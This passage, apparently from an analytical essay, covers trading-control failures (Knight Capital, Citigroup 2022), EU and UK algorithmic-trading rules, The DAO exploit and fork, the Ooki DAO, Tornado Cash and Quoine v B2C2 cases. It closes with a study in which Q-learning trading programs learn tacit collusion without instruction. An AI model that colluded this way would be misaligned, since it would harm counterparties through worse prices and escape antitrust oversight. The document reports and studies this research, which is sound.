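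The rule makes one firm answerable for every order that passes through its connection, whether a customer, an employee or a program produced it. But the controls it requires need only be "reasonably designed", so a broker whose sound controls fail once may have a defence that Knight did not.

The chief executive's certificate was less effective than the other requirements. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed, but still counted it as a violation by the firm. Correct wording would not have helped much, because the review behind the certificate had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without ever considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The order charged the firm but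 no individuals.

Knight, and ultimately its owners, bore the trading loss. The loss left the firm with what the SEC called significant problems with its net capital, the financial cushion that brokers must hold. In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings. That October the SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of the loss, so the loss gave firms a much stronger reason to spend on controls than the fine did. The fine went to the US Treasury, not to traders who had received worse prices. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

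Brokers must apply the same rule to crypto assets that legally count as securities, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. But a program that trades from its owner's wallet on a public blockchain has no broker to check its orders, so any limit has to come from the wallet or the smart contracts it uses.

### European controls and the kill switch

The EU places similar duties on investment firms that use algorithmic trading. The main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. Britain kept these rules after it left the EU. Firms must check orders before they reach a trading venue, monitor trading as it happens and watch their risk after trades execute. The pre-trade checks include limits on price, order value and volume, the number of messages sent to a venue and how many times a strategy may repeat itself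 automatically.

RTS 6 also requires a kill switch ("kill functionality"). A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. Guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, allows firms to combine switches and procedures, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order. ESMA's example is a button at the highest level of a unified system.

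If Knight had only cancelled its orders, the router would have kept sending new ones while it stayed connected. A firm in Knight's position therefore also has to disconnect the program. It needs someone with the authority to do so before anyone has found the cause, since Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for it.

### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, in a basket that followed an index. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the price of a unit as about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

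The trader checked one field on the screen, which should have shown the total value. Because the price feed was unavailable, the system used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The system then produced 711 warnings in a single window, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of those with one click. A second window showed that about $196 billion of orders remained, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders went to an execution algorithm set to spread the sales over the rest of the day.

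| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader intended | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks in the order system | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the execution system | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, but the basket contained 349 stocks at an average of about $1.3 billion each, so most of the orders passed. The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on the total since May 2013, which stood at $4 billion in 2022, but nobody had added one in London.

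Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% during the volatile markets at the start of the COVID pandemic and had not reviewed it since. At 5%, it would have suspended more of the orders.

The staff responsible for monitoring the orders did not notice the mistake. The usual team had handed this work to another desk because of staff leave, and that desk did not escalate the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. A third team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, raised the problem by e-mail 20 minutes after the incident ended. The trader noticed an unexpected risk figure at 9:07, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after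 sending them. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it a further £33.9 million. Barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describe this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says supervisors had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. It also criticises Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. Knight had a similar weakness, because its router kept trading even though another Knight system had recorded the orders as filled.

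Controls had improved in the ten years between the two accidents. Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken basket and lost about a tenth of what Knight had lost. Hard blocks and automatic suspensions stopped most of the orders, and the trader had chosen a slow execution algorithm, which left time to notice the mistake. But the firm lacked a basic limit on the basket's total value, even though another of its offices had one. Citigroup added the missing block within two weeks, also at $4 billion. That is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, but the firm also cut the hard limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

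### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many of them, the checks ran on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm, an arrangement Knight's router lacked.

The procedures around the controls were weaker. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for them, and compliance staff did not understand how they worked. Some had outdated or unclear procedures for testing and installing algorithms, the area where Knight's accident began. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the seller's simulations to test them. The FCA later disclosed that it had required two firms to formally attest to their progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, FCA, 2025).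 The sample was small, and the FCA worked mainly from the firms' own assessments, a data request and meetings. This evidence can show whether a firm has a limit, but not how the limit would perform in a real accident.

A 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted ESMA and national regulators in the EU to examine firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls, but that their quality varied and some were not robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026, is not binding, but it is more specific than RTS 6 about what regulators should look for.

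ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it or get around it by splitting the order. It also recommends that traders should have to do something deliberate to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order details. At Citigroup, that might have revealed that a number was in the wrong box.

The briefing also addresses the fault that caused Knight's losses. ESMA expects firms to check each child order and to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, so that they catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. The American rule had already required brokers to have controls against duplicate orders since 2011. Regulators still spelled out the check more than thirteen years after Knight, which suggests that some firms were not doing it.

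Firms now also use machine learning and generative AI to produce the signals that conventional trading algorithms act on, often with no person in between. ESMA wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their limits. A series of small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

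ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That may be hard with models as complex as those some banks and insurers described to the Bank of England.

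## The DAO, 2016: a smart contract that enforced the wrong result

Citigroup's trader could cancel the rest of the mistaken basket, and Knight could have disconnected its router. A program on a public blockchain may offer neither option, because its designers often want it to be unstoppable. In June 2016, one user took about a third of the money in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on such a program. The network ran the fund's code exactly as its developers had written it.

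### Contracts that carry themselves out

Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist, described smart contracts in the 1990s, long before blockchains existed. He saw the vending machine as their primitive ancestor, since it takes coins and releases a drink without a shopkeeper. In another of his examples, a bank takes control of a car's digital keys when the borrower stops paying. Szabo saw that such a contract would need exceptions, so that it wouldn't disable a car traveling at 75 mph on the freeway.

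Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, made such contracts practical. A developer publishes a program on the ledger, where it gets its own address and can hold ether, Ethereum's currency. A user runs the program by sending a signed transaction to that address and paying a fee for the computation. A participant in the network adds the transaction to a block, and every full node (a computer that keeps and checks the ledger) runs the same code on the same inputs. The nodes should all reach the same balances, and each rejects any block whose results differ from its own.

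The code at an address normally doesn't change after the developer publishes it. Developers who want to make changes later can publish a small contract that forwards each request to a second one, and let an administrator replace the second with a new version. Without an arrangement like this, even the author can't correct a mistake. There is also no official who decides whether a transaction should go through. If one block producer leaves it out, another can include it a few seconds later.

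Suppose a restaurant in Lisbon orders a website from a designer in Manila for 2 ether, and neither trusts the other to go first. The restaurant pays the money into a smart contract with two rules:

- if the restaurant confirms delivery, pay the designer
- if 60 days pass without confirmation, refund the restaurant

The designer can see that the money is there and that the restaurant can't spend it on something else. Because the contract holds the money, neither side has to trust an escrow company to stay honest and solvent.

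The contract can't check whether the website is any good, or whether it exists. If the restaurant takes the site and never confirms, the contract refunds the restaurant. The parties could add an arbitrator whose signature can send the 2 ether only to the designer or the restaurant. They would again have to trust a person, though one who couldn't take the money. Both sides would still depend on the code being correct.

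### How one user took 3.6 million ether

The DAO was named after the "decentralised autonomous organisation", a group that manages shared money through smart contracts and its members' votes. Slock.it, a German company, wrote most of the code. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016, investors exchanged about 12 million ether, worth about $150 million when the sale closed, for voting tokens. Anyone could propose a project, and the contract would pay for those the token holders voted to approve.

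A holder who disagreed with the majority could leave by "splitting", which moved their share of the ether into a new fund with the same rules. The code moved the share, then paid any rewards due, and only then set the holder's balance to zero. On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract can trigger that contract's code. The attacker's contract used the reward payment to request another split before its balance was set to zero, so each repeated split moved the same share again.

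The contract updated its running total too late to count withdrawals still in progress. Some of Knight's position limits had a similar gap. The usual fix is to reduce the balance before sending any money. If the recipient's code then requests a second withdrawal, there is nothing left to withdraw.

A ceiling on total withdrawals would have limited the damage even if nobody had known about the bug. With a limit of 1% of the fund a day, for example, the attacker could have taken about 120,000 ether on the first day. But honest investors might have had to wait to withdraw.

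The attack began on 17 June and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth between $50 million and $60 million. Three researchers had called for a moratorium on The DAO in late May because of flaws in its voting rules, and programmers had publicised the type of withdrawal bug the attacker later used in early June. Slock.it's Stephan Tual wrote on 12 June that the bug put no DAO funds at risk. After the theft, a group of volunteers used the same bug to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

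The stolen ether was in a new fund that copied The DAO's rules, and those rules blocked withdrawals for several weeks. Ethereum's developers and users had that long to decide what to do.

### The fork of July 2016

The first plan was for the miners, who produced Ethereum's blocks at the time, to refuse any transaction that moved the stolen money. At the end of June, researchers found that this would have let an attacker flood the network with heavy computations without paying fees. A miner often has to run a transaction to find out whether it touches a particular contract, and under the plan the miner would have earned no fee for one that did.

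Developers then wrote a new version of the Ethereum software with a one-off exception. At block 1,920,000, reached on 20 July, every computer running the new version moved the ether from The DAO and its offshoots to a refund contract. No private key had authorised this transfer, and the theft stayed on the ledger. Token holders could collect 1 ether for every 100 tokens, roughly what most had paid.

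Nobody could force node operators to install the new version, but most installed it. A minority kept the old rules, under which the refund never happened, and their ledger continues as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. Anyone who held ether before the fork now held coins on both ledgers, and the attacker kept the stolen coins on Ethereum Classic.

The fork returned the investors' ether even though nobody had established who took it, and prosecutors have never charged anyone with the theft. It also showed that a smart contract is not completely unstoppable, since a large enough majority of the people running the network could override The DAO's code, even though no single official could.

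### "Code is law"

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law" in 1999 to describe how the design of software limits what people can do on the internet, much as laws do. Supporters of Ethereum Classic turned it into the principle that users of a smart contract have agreed to whatever it permits.

Opponents of the fork had good support in The DAO's published terms, which made the code on the blockchain the whole agreement and gave it priority over any explanation in ordinary language. An anonymous letter that claimed to come from the attacker cited these terms to call the withdrawal legitimate, though its digital signature was invalid. Opponents also worried that a majority able to take back the attacker's ether could take anyone's, and that governments would learn that they could pressure Ethereum's developers.

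Those who wanted the reversal replied that nobody had bought tokens in the belief that one holder could empty the fund. Few investors could have read the code well enough to find a flaw its own programmers had missed, so they can hardly be said to have consented to it. The circumstances were also unusually favourable to a reversal, because the ether was still locked up and would not have to be taken from an innocent person who had accepted it as payment. The DAO held about 15% of all ether, so the prospect of leaving a large part of that with a thief worried even people who had never invested in the fund.

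The argument from consent is the weakest part of "code is law". The terms establish which document prevails if the code and the sales material conflict, but they don't show that anybody meant to allow repeated withdrawals of the same share. The worry about precedent deserves more weight, and there is some evidence on it. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a shared piece of code on which many Ethereum wallets depended, freezing over 500,000 ether. The owners were known and no thief held the money, yet a proposal to restore it failed to win enough support and developers never adopted it. So one reversal did not make reversals routine, but it gave the victims of later accidents good reason to ask why The DAO's investors got their money back and they did not.

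The decision to fork was not very democratic either. In an informal poll that weighted votes by ether held, about 87% favoured the fork, but the votes represented only about 5% of all ether.

American courts have not adopted "code is law", although some defendants accused of exploiting crypto systems have won. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) describes the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who manipulated Mango Markets, a DeFi trading platform, and withdrew more than $100 million. A jury convicted him, but in 2025 the judge set aside the wire-fraud verdict because wire fraud requires a materially false representation and prosecutors had not proved one. The ruling did not settle whether such a withdrawal breaks another law or whether the victims could sue to recover their money.

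### The SEC on who stood behind The DAO

The SEC investigated whether the sale of DAO tokens had broken American securities law. Its July 2017 report applied a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves. Under that test, an investment is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. A fund that really ran itself, or was run by its investors, might not have met the last condition.

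The SEC found that investors had relied on identifiable people. Slock.it and its founders had created The DAO, promoted it and answered questions about it, and investors expected them to keep looking after it. Slock.it had also chosen the "curators", who decided which proposals could go to a vote. Token holders were scattered and mostly anonymous, so they could not easily act together, and their votes gave them little control. The SEC therefore concluded that the tokens were securities. When it announced the report, the SEC (2017) said that whether an offer involves a security depends on the facts and "economic realities", whatever the technology or terminology.

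Jayanth Varma, a finance professor in India, thought this conclusion was probably correct but accused the SEC of omitting or misrepresenting important facts. One of his objections in *The SEC and The DAO* is to the passage saying that holders could vote only on proposals the curators had approved. Holders could get around the curators by splitting off and appointing new ones. It is unclear whether ordinary investors would have managed this, and the split function also contained the bug.

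The SEC brought no enforcement action. In its report, it identified who was behind the fund for the purposes of securities law, but did not decide whether Slock.it owed anyone compensation for faulty code. The fork had already refunded the investors, so they had little reason to sue.

### Ooki DAO: suing the token holders as a group

bZeroX, an American company, ran a DeFi protocol for trading with borrowed money. In August 2021 its founders tried to remove identifiable people from control of the protocol by handing it over to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO, whose token holders could vote to change the code. One founder had told the community that the move would protect the project from regulators.

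The CFTC fined the company and its founders $250,000 in September 2022 and sued the DAO on the same day for offering illegal leveraged trading. It served the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this and ruled that a DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, the legal category that covers many clubs. Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website to close.

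Only one side argued the case, so the judgment is a weak precedent on whether the trading rules applied. It also doesn't settle who has to pay. The CFTC had defined the association as the token holders who voted, so a holder who voted for better safety checks would be a member, but a larger holder who never voted would not. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that this punished people for taking part in governance.

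In a separate case, customers who lost money in a $55 million theft from the same protocol sued the DAO and several token holders. In March 2023, another California judge allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that the token holders were partners in a general partnership, where each partner can be liable for all of the debts. Supporters of a program with no company behind it may therefore risk more than shareholders, who can normally lose only what they invested.

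### Tornado Cash: code that nobody could change

Ooki DAO's members could vote to alter their protocol, but the developers of Tornado Cash gave up the power to change its main contracts in May 2020. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides the link between the sender and recipient of crypto. Users deposit a standard amount, such as 10 ether, into a shared pool and keep a secret code. To withdraw the same amount later to a new address, they submit a mathematical proof that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one.

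Both thieves and people who want ordinary privacy use mixers, because anyone can otherwise look up a wallet's payments. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Americans could no longer lawfully deal with its contracts, but the contracts kept working for anyone who ignored the ban.

Six users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in their favour. The statute let the Treasury block the "property" of foreign persons. The judges held that property must be something a person can own. They found that nobody could own the immutable contracts, because nobody could change them, switch them off or stop others from using them. The ruling did not cover contracts that somebody could still alter. The court acknowledged the danger of misuse but said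 updating the law was a job for Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling concerned the status of the code, but the prosecution of Roman Storm, one of its developers, is about his conduct. Storm and his colleagues had also built and maintained a website that most people used to reach the contracts, and prosecutors alleged that they profited from the service. Prosecutors charged him with three conspiracies. Protos reports in *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* that they accused him of knowingly helping criminals conceal over $1 billion in stolen crypto, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violating sanctions.

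In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm on the licensing count and could not agree on the other two. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those two counts in October 2026. The request came from the office of Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC when it published its report on The DAO. Storm's motion for acquittal on the licensing count was still pending. He faced up to five years in prison on that count and up to 40 more on the others, according to CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*.

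Storm described the prosecution as punishment for open-source code, for a protocol he didn't control and transactions he never touched. That fairly describes the immutable contracts after May 2020, but not the website, which the team could have changed or taken down. Before the trial, the judge had rejected the argument that a money-transmitting business must control its customers' money. In May 2024, a Dutch court went further and sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. It did not accept that the software's independence excused the people who designed it that way. Pertsev appealed.

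### The EU Data Act's stopping requirement

The EU has tried to require an off switch, but only for a narrow class of smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, such as one that gives a repair firm access to a machine's sensor readings for as long as the firm keeps paying. It would not cover an investment fund like The DAO. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the main requirements, including access controls, archives of the code and transactions, and a way to safely terminate or interrupt the contract. These duties fall on the vendor of the application or, if there is none, on whoever deploys the contract for others as part of their business.

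In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) reproduces the Commission's reasons, which are that no harmonised standards exist, terms such as "robustness" lack clear definitions, and a stopping mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can change. Brando Benifei, the member who drafted the opinion, wants to keep minimum requirements so that these smart contracts remain secure and controllable.

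The deletion of Article 36 was not yet law in November 2026. A negotiating draft from May kept both the deletion and the Commission's reasons for it (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on the data rules on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Only the part of the package about AI has been adopted (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). Parliament's position is due in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), followed by negotiations between the institutions. Article 36 remains in force until those negotiations finish.

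The Commission's point about incompatibility is only partly right. A developer can include a pause function that makes a contract refuse new requests without changing any past record on the ledger. But a pause function does conflict with the wish to have nobody in charge, because somebody must hold the key to it. That person could misuse the key or lose it to a thief, and regulators and courts would know whom to approach. Under the American ruling on Tornado Cash, a developer who gives up all control may put the code beyond the reach of sanctions, so American law gives some developers a reason to remove the pause function that Article 36 requires.

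A pause can also do harm. If it freezes a lending contract while prices are falling, borrowers can't add collateral to save their loans. Developers can limit the power to pause by requiring several people to sign, letting the pause expire after a few days, or blocking only deposits so that users can still withdraw. Blocking only deposits would not have helped The DAO, because its bug was in the withdrawals.

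## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

Unlike the developers of Tornado Cash, a company that runs an exchange can undo a transaction by changing the balances in its own database. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a crypto exchange in Singapore, cancelled 13 trades made at about 250 times the market price. B2C2, the trader that had profited, sued. Programs had made the trades overnight, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The details come from the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

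### The trades of 19 April 2017

Quoine ran an exchange where customers could trade ether for bitcoin. It was also the exchange's main market maker, and its chief technical officer estimated that it did about 98% of the market-making. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders. On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the alert for such faults was switched off.

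Over the next six days, trading used up most of the orders that remained. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually estimated what it would cost them to buy that ether back at the prices in the order book. With few sell orders left, the estimate rose sharply. By this estimate, their collateral no longer covered their loans, so the software placed orders in their names to buy ether at the best price available.

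B2C2, an English company, also made markets on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had designed almost all of its trading program, which normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders in the book. The program would fail if the book was empty, so Boonen gave it a fallback price, called the "deep price". For sales of ether, he first set this at a very high number, then at 50 bitcoin per ether, and finally at 10. The market rate on 19 April was about 0.04 bitcoin.

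That night the fallback took effect, and B2C2's program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. Through the forced purchases, Pulsar and Tomita bought 309.2518 ether at these prices for 3,092.517116 bitcoin, which would have cost about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange spent some 3,000 on its behalf because the software did not check whether a customer had enough. That check would have prevented most of the loss, and a price band like the ones American stock exchanges use would probably have prevented all of it.

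At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and restored the old balances. By then, B2C2's program had used nine other exchanges to sell just under a third of the bitcoin.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's terms made a filled order "irreversible". In March 2017 Quoine posted a risk statement on its website saying that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this statement did not change the contract, because Quoine had not told customers that it would. B2C2 won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). On appeal, Quoine relied mainly on the law of unilateral mistake.

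Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Equity also allows a court to set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake but also acted unconscionably.

Four of the five appeal judges rejected this defence. They first held that the trades were contracts, even though nobody on either side knew beforehand that they would happen or at what price. They drew on an older case about a car park, in which the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer to anyone who puts money in, even when the owner isn't there. B2C2 and the two borrowers had likewise accepted in advance whatever the programs did within their programmed limits.

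It was harder to decide what B2C2 had known. Its program was deterministic, which the judges defined as always producing the same output from the same input. Such a program does what its programmer told it to do, so the judges worked backwards from its output to the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen.

The trial judge had asked what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The Singapore Court of Appeal extended the period to when the contract was made and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise, a trader could discover that another firm's system had failed, leave his own program running to profit from it, and then plead that he hadn't known about the failure when he wrote the code.

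The majority's test has two parts:

- Did the programmer know, or should he have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer?
- Was he acting to take advantage of such a mistake?

The programmer does not have to foresee the particular fault. A programmer who sets an absurd price to catch other people's typing errors fails the test even if the error comes years later.

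Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. He had not thought about customers with loans, and he did not know that the Quoter Program had failed. The majority considered his e-mail irrelevant to what he knew before the trades, and thought his surprise made it less likely that he had set a trap.

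The majority also held that the borrowers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. The price was what both programs had been set to offer and accept. The borrowers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's exchange would work properly, and a false assumption about the circumstances does not make a contract void at common law.

Quoine had asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor just before the trades, where no one would have agreed to pay 10 bitcoin. The majority called this scenario "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

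Quoine was therefore liable for breaking its contract with B2C2. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because the price had risen so much that doing so would have caused substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages to be decided later. The appeal judges overturned his separate finding that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

### Lord Mance's dissent

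Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, was the fifth judge. He agreed that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel and that the common law of mistake did not apply. But he thought equity should allow a court to set the trades aside.

Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening in the market at the time. If the trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, Mance thought the contract should be voidable. He had little doubt that a trader would have seen this, because B2C2 itself had diagnosed a "database breakdown" in an e-mail as soon as it saw the trades. He found it curious that the trial judge had not mentioned the e-mail.

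Mance's main objection to the majority's test was that it ignores the state of the market when the contract is made. People dealing face to face often recognise a mistake from what they know of the market. If a seller quotes a price per pound when the trade always quotes per piece, a buyer who knows the market will notice. The majority looked instead at what Boonen believed long before the trades, when he could not have known about the password change. Boonen could fail the test only if he had believed that every possible trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. Mance thought computers should be "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

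He did not think Quoine's carelessness settled the matter either. The same trades might have happened without anyone being at fault, for example if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter Program. Cancelling the trades would only take a windfall away from B2C2. He preferred equity to a rule that makes the contract void from the start, partly because a court applying equity could refuse to cancel if B2C2's program had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

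The majority's test does reward programmers for not asking why anyone would accept their offers. Boonen succeeded partly because he had not thought through how anyone would come to pay 10 bitcoin for an ether. A more careful programmer might have realized that only a broken system would accept the offer, and would then have had a weaker case.

But Mance's test becomes harder to apply as prices get less extreme. Almost anyone would recognise an error at 250 times the market rate, but in a market as volatile as crypto, honest traders could disagree about whether twice the rate was an error. Delay is also a problem, because programs can resell within seconds. B2C2 had sold almost a third of the bitcoin before Quoine acted. Nobody argued in court that those sales should prevent a reversal, so the judges did not have to decide who would bear the cost of unwinding them.

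An exchange can avoid much of this difficulty by cancelling trades beyond a fixed price threshold, as American exchanges did after the Flash Crash, because the threshold does not depend on what any trader knew. The exchange can put the threshold in its terms in advance and make sure that customers see it. Quoine's risk statement was a poor attempt at this. The majority thought that, even if the statement had been part of the contract, it would have covered only prices that Quoine's own system had miscalculated.

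### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Boonen chose the number 10, so a judge could ask him why. If a program has learned its strategy by trial and error, there may be nobody who can explain the numbers it uses. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) gives an example of a strategy that no programmer chose. In its simulated market, trading programs learned to make higher profits by competing less, without communicating, making an agreement or being instructed to do so.

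The market is a modified version of Albert Kyle's standard 1985 economic model. In each round, a few informed traders receive a signal about what an asset will be worth at the end of the round. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Other investors ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total flow of orders and sets a price, trying to keep it close to the asset's true value without holding too much of the asset. The next round has a new asset but the same traders.

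A simpler, invented example shows why informed traders would want to limit their trading. Suppose an asset is worth 112, its price starts at 100, and each unit that trader A or B buys raises the price they both pay by 1.

| Units bought by A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 108 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 | 106 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 and 3 | 107 | 20 | 15 |

If both buy 4, neither can do better by changing alone. They would both earn more by buying 3, but then each is tempted to buy 4. A price trigger can remove the temptation. If the price reaches 107, both go back to buying 4 for the next few rounds. Cheating then gains 2 once and loses 2 in every round of punishment, so it is unprofitable if the punishment lasts more than one round. The people who sell to A and B lose because they receive 106 instead of 108. The price is also further from the true value of 112.

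In the simulation, the informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning from rewards. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value *Q* for every combination of a situation and a quantity to trade. The situation consists of the last round's price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's value. The program usually picks the quantity with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random, which it does less and less often over time. After each round it updates one entry in the table:

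- new *Q* = (1 − *a*) × old *Q* + *a* × (profit + *d* × best *Q* in the new situation)

Here *a* is the weight on new experience, and *d* is the weight on future profit. The program has no information about who the other traders are or how the market maker sets prices.

Dou and colleagues found that these programs learned to collude across a wide range of market conditions and learning settings. The programs colluded in one of two ways, depending on how much the price revealed about other traders' behaviour.

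When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs ended up with a strategy very close to a price trigger. At first they often acted at random, and heavy trading was profitable against random opponents. Once all of them traded heavily, those profits fell. Their occasional experiments then showed that light trading was more profitable after rounds with only moderate price moves. Light trading led to more moderate price moves, so the pattern reinforced itself. After a large price move, heavy trading was still the best choice, and it worked as a punishment when all the programs switched to it.

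When prices were too noisy for a price trigger to work, the programs often avoided heavy trading because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program buys heavily just as noise traders also happen to buy, so the price jumps and the program does badly. It lowers its estimate of how profitable heavy buying is and stops doing it, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky result has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps using the lucky strategy and soon gets more typical results. Over time, the programs give up heavy trading even where it would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

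Aaron Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, so there can be none without agreement or intent. This is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of the word. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, which are profits above the competitive level from trading less aggressively, when each trader could gain in the short run by trading more aggressively. But the people on the other side of the trades would be no better off if this behaviour had another name. American antitrust enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and Dou and colleagues argue that enforcement therefore leaves this kind of behaviour largely untouched.

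The experiment does not show that trading programs collude in real markets. Its programs use a table of estimates, which is much simpler than the models trading firms may use, and the number of informed traders is small and fixed. In a real market, a newcomer with the same information could trade heavily and take some of the profit. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, points out that it concerns how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised, and a real market may change before that happens. The July 2025 version was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

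### Applying the programmer test to a learning program

The *Quoine* test deals with mistakes about a contract, so it would not directly govern a case about collusion. But the experiment shows a situation in which asking the programmer would not explain the trade. The programmer of a Q-learning trader chose the learning rule and the goal of making a profit, but not the decision to buy 3 units instead of 4. If a judge asked why the program bought only 3, the programmer could only point to the numbers in its table.

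The line between deterministic and other programs is also slightly misplaced, because it matters more whether a person chose the response than whether the program repeats it. Once a Q-learning program has stopped experimenting and updating its table, it always gives the same output for the same input, just as B2C2's program did. The appeal judges treated this as equivalent to being unable to develop its own responses, but a Q-learning program develops its responses through learning before it starts repeating them.

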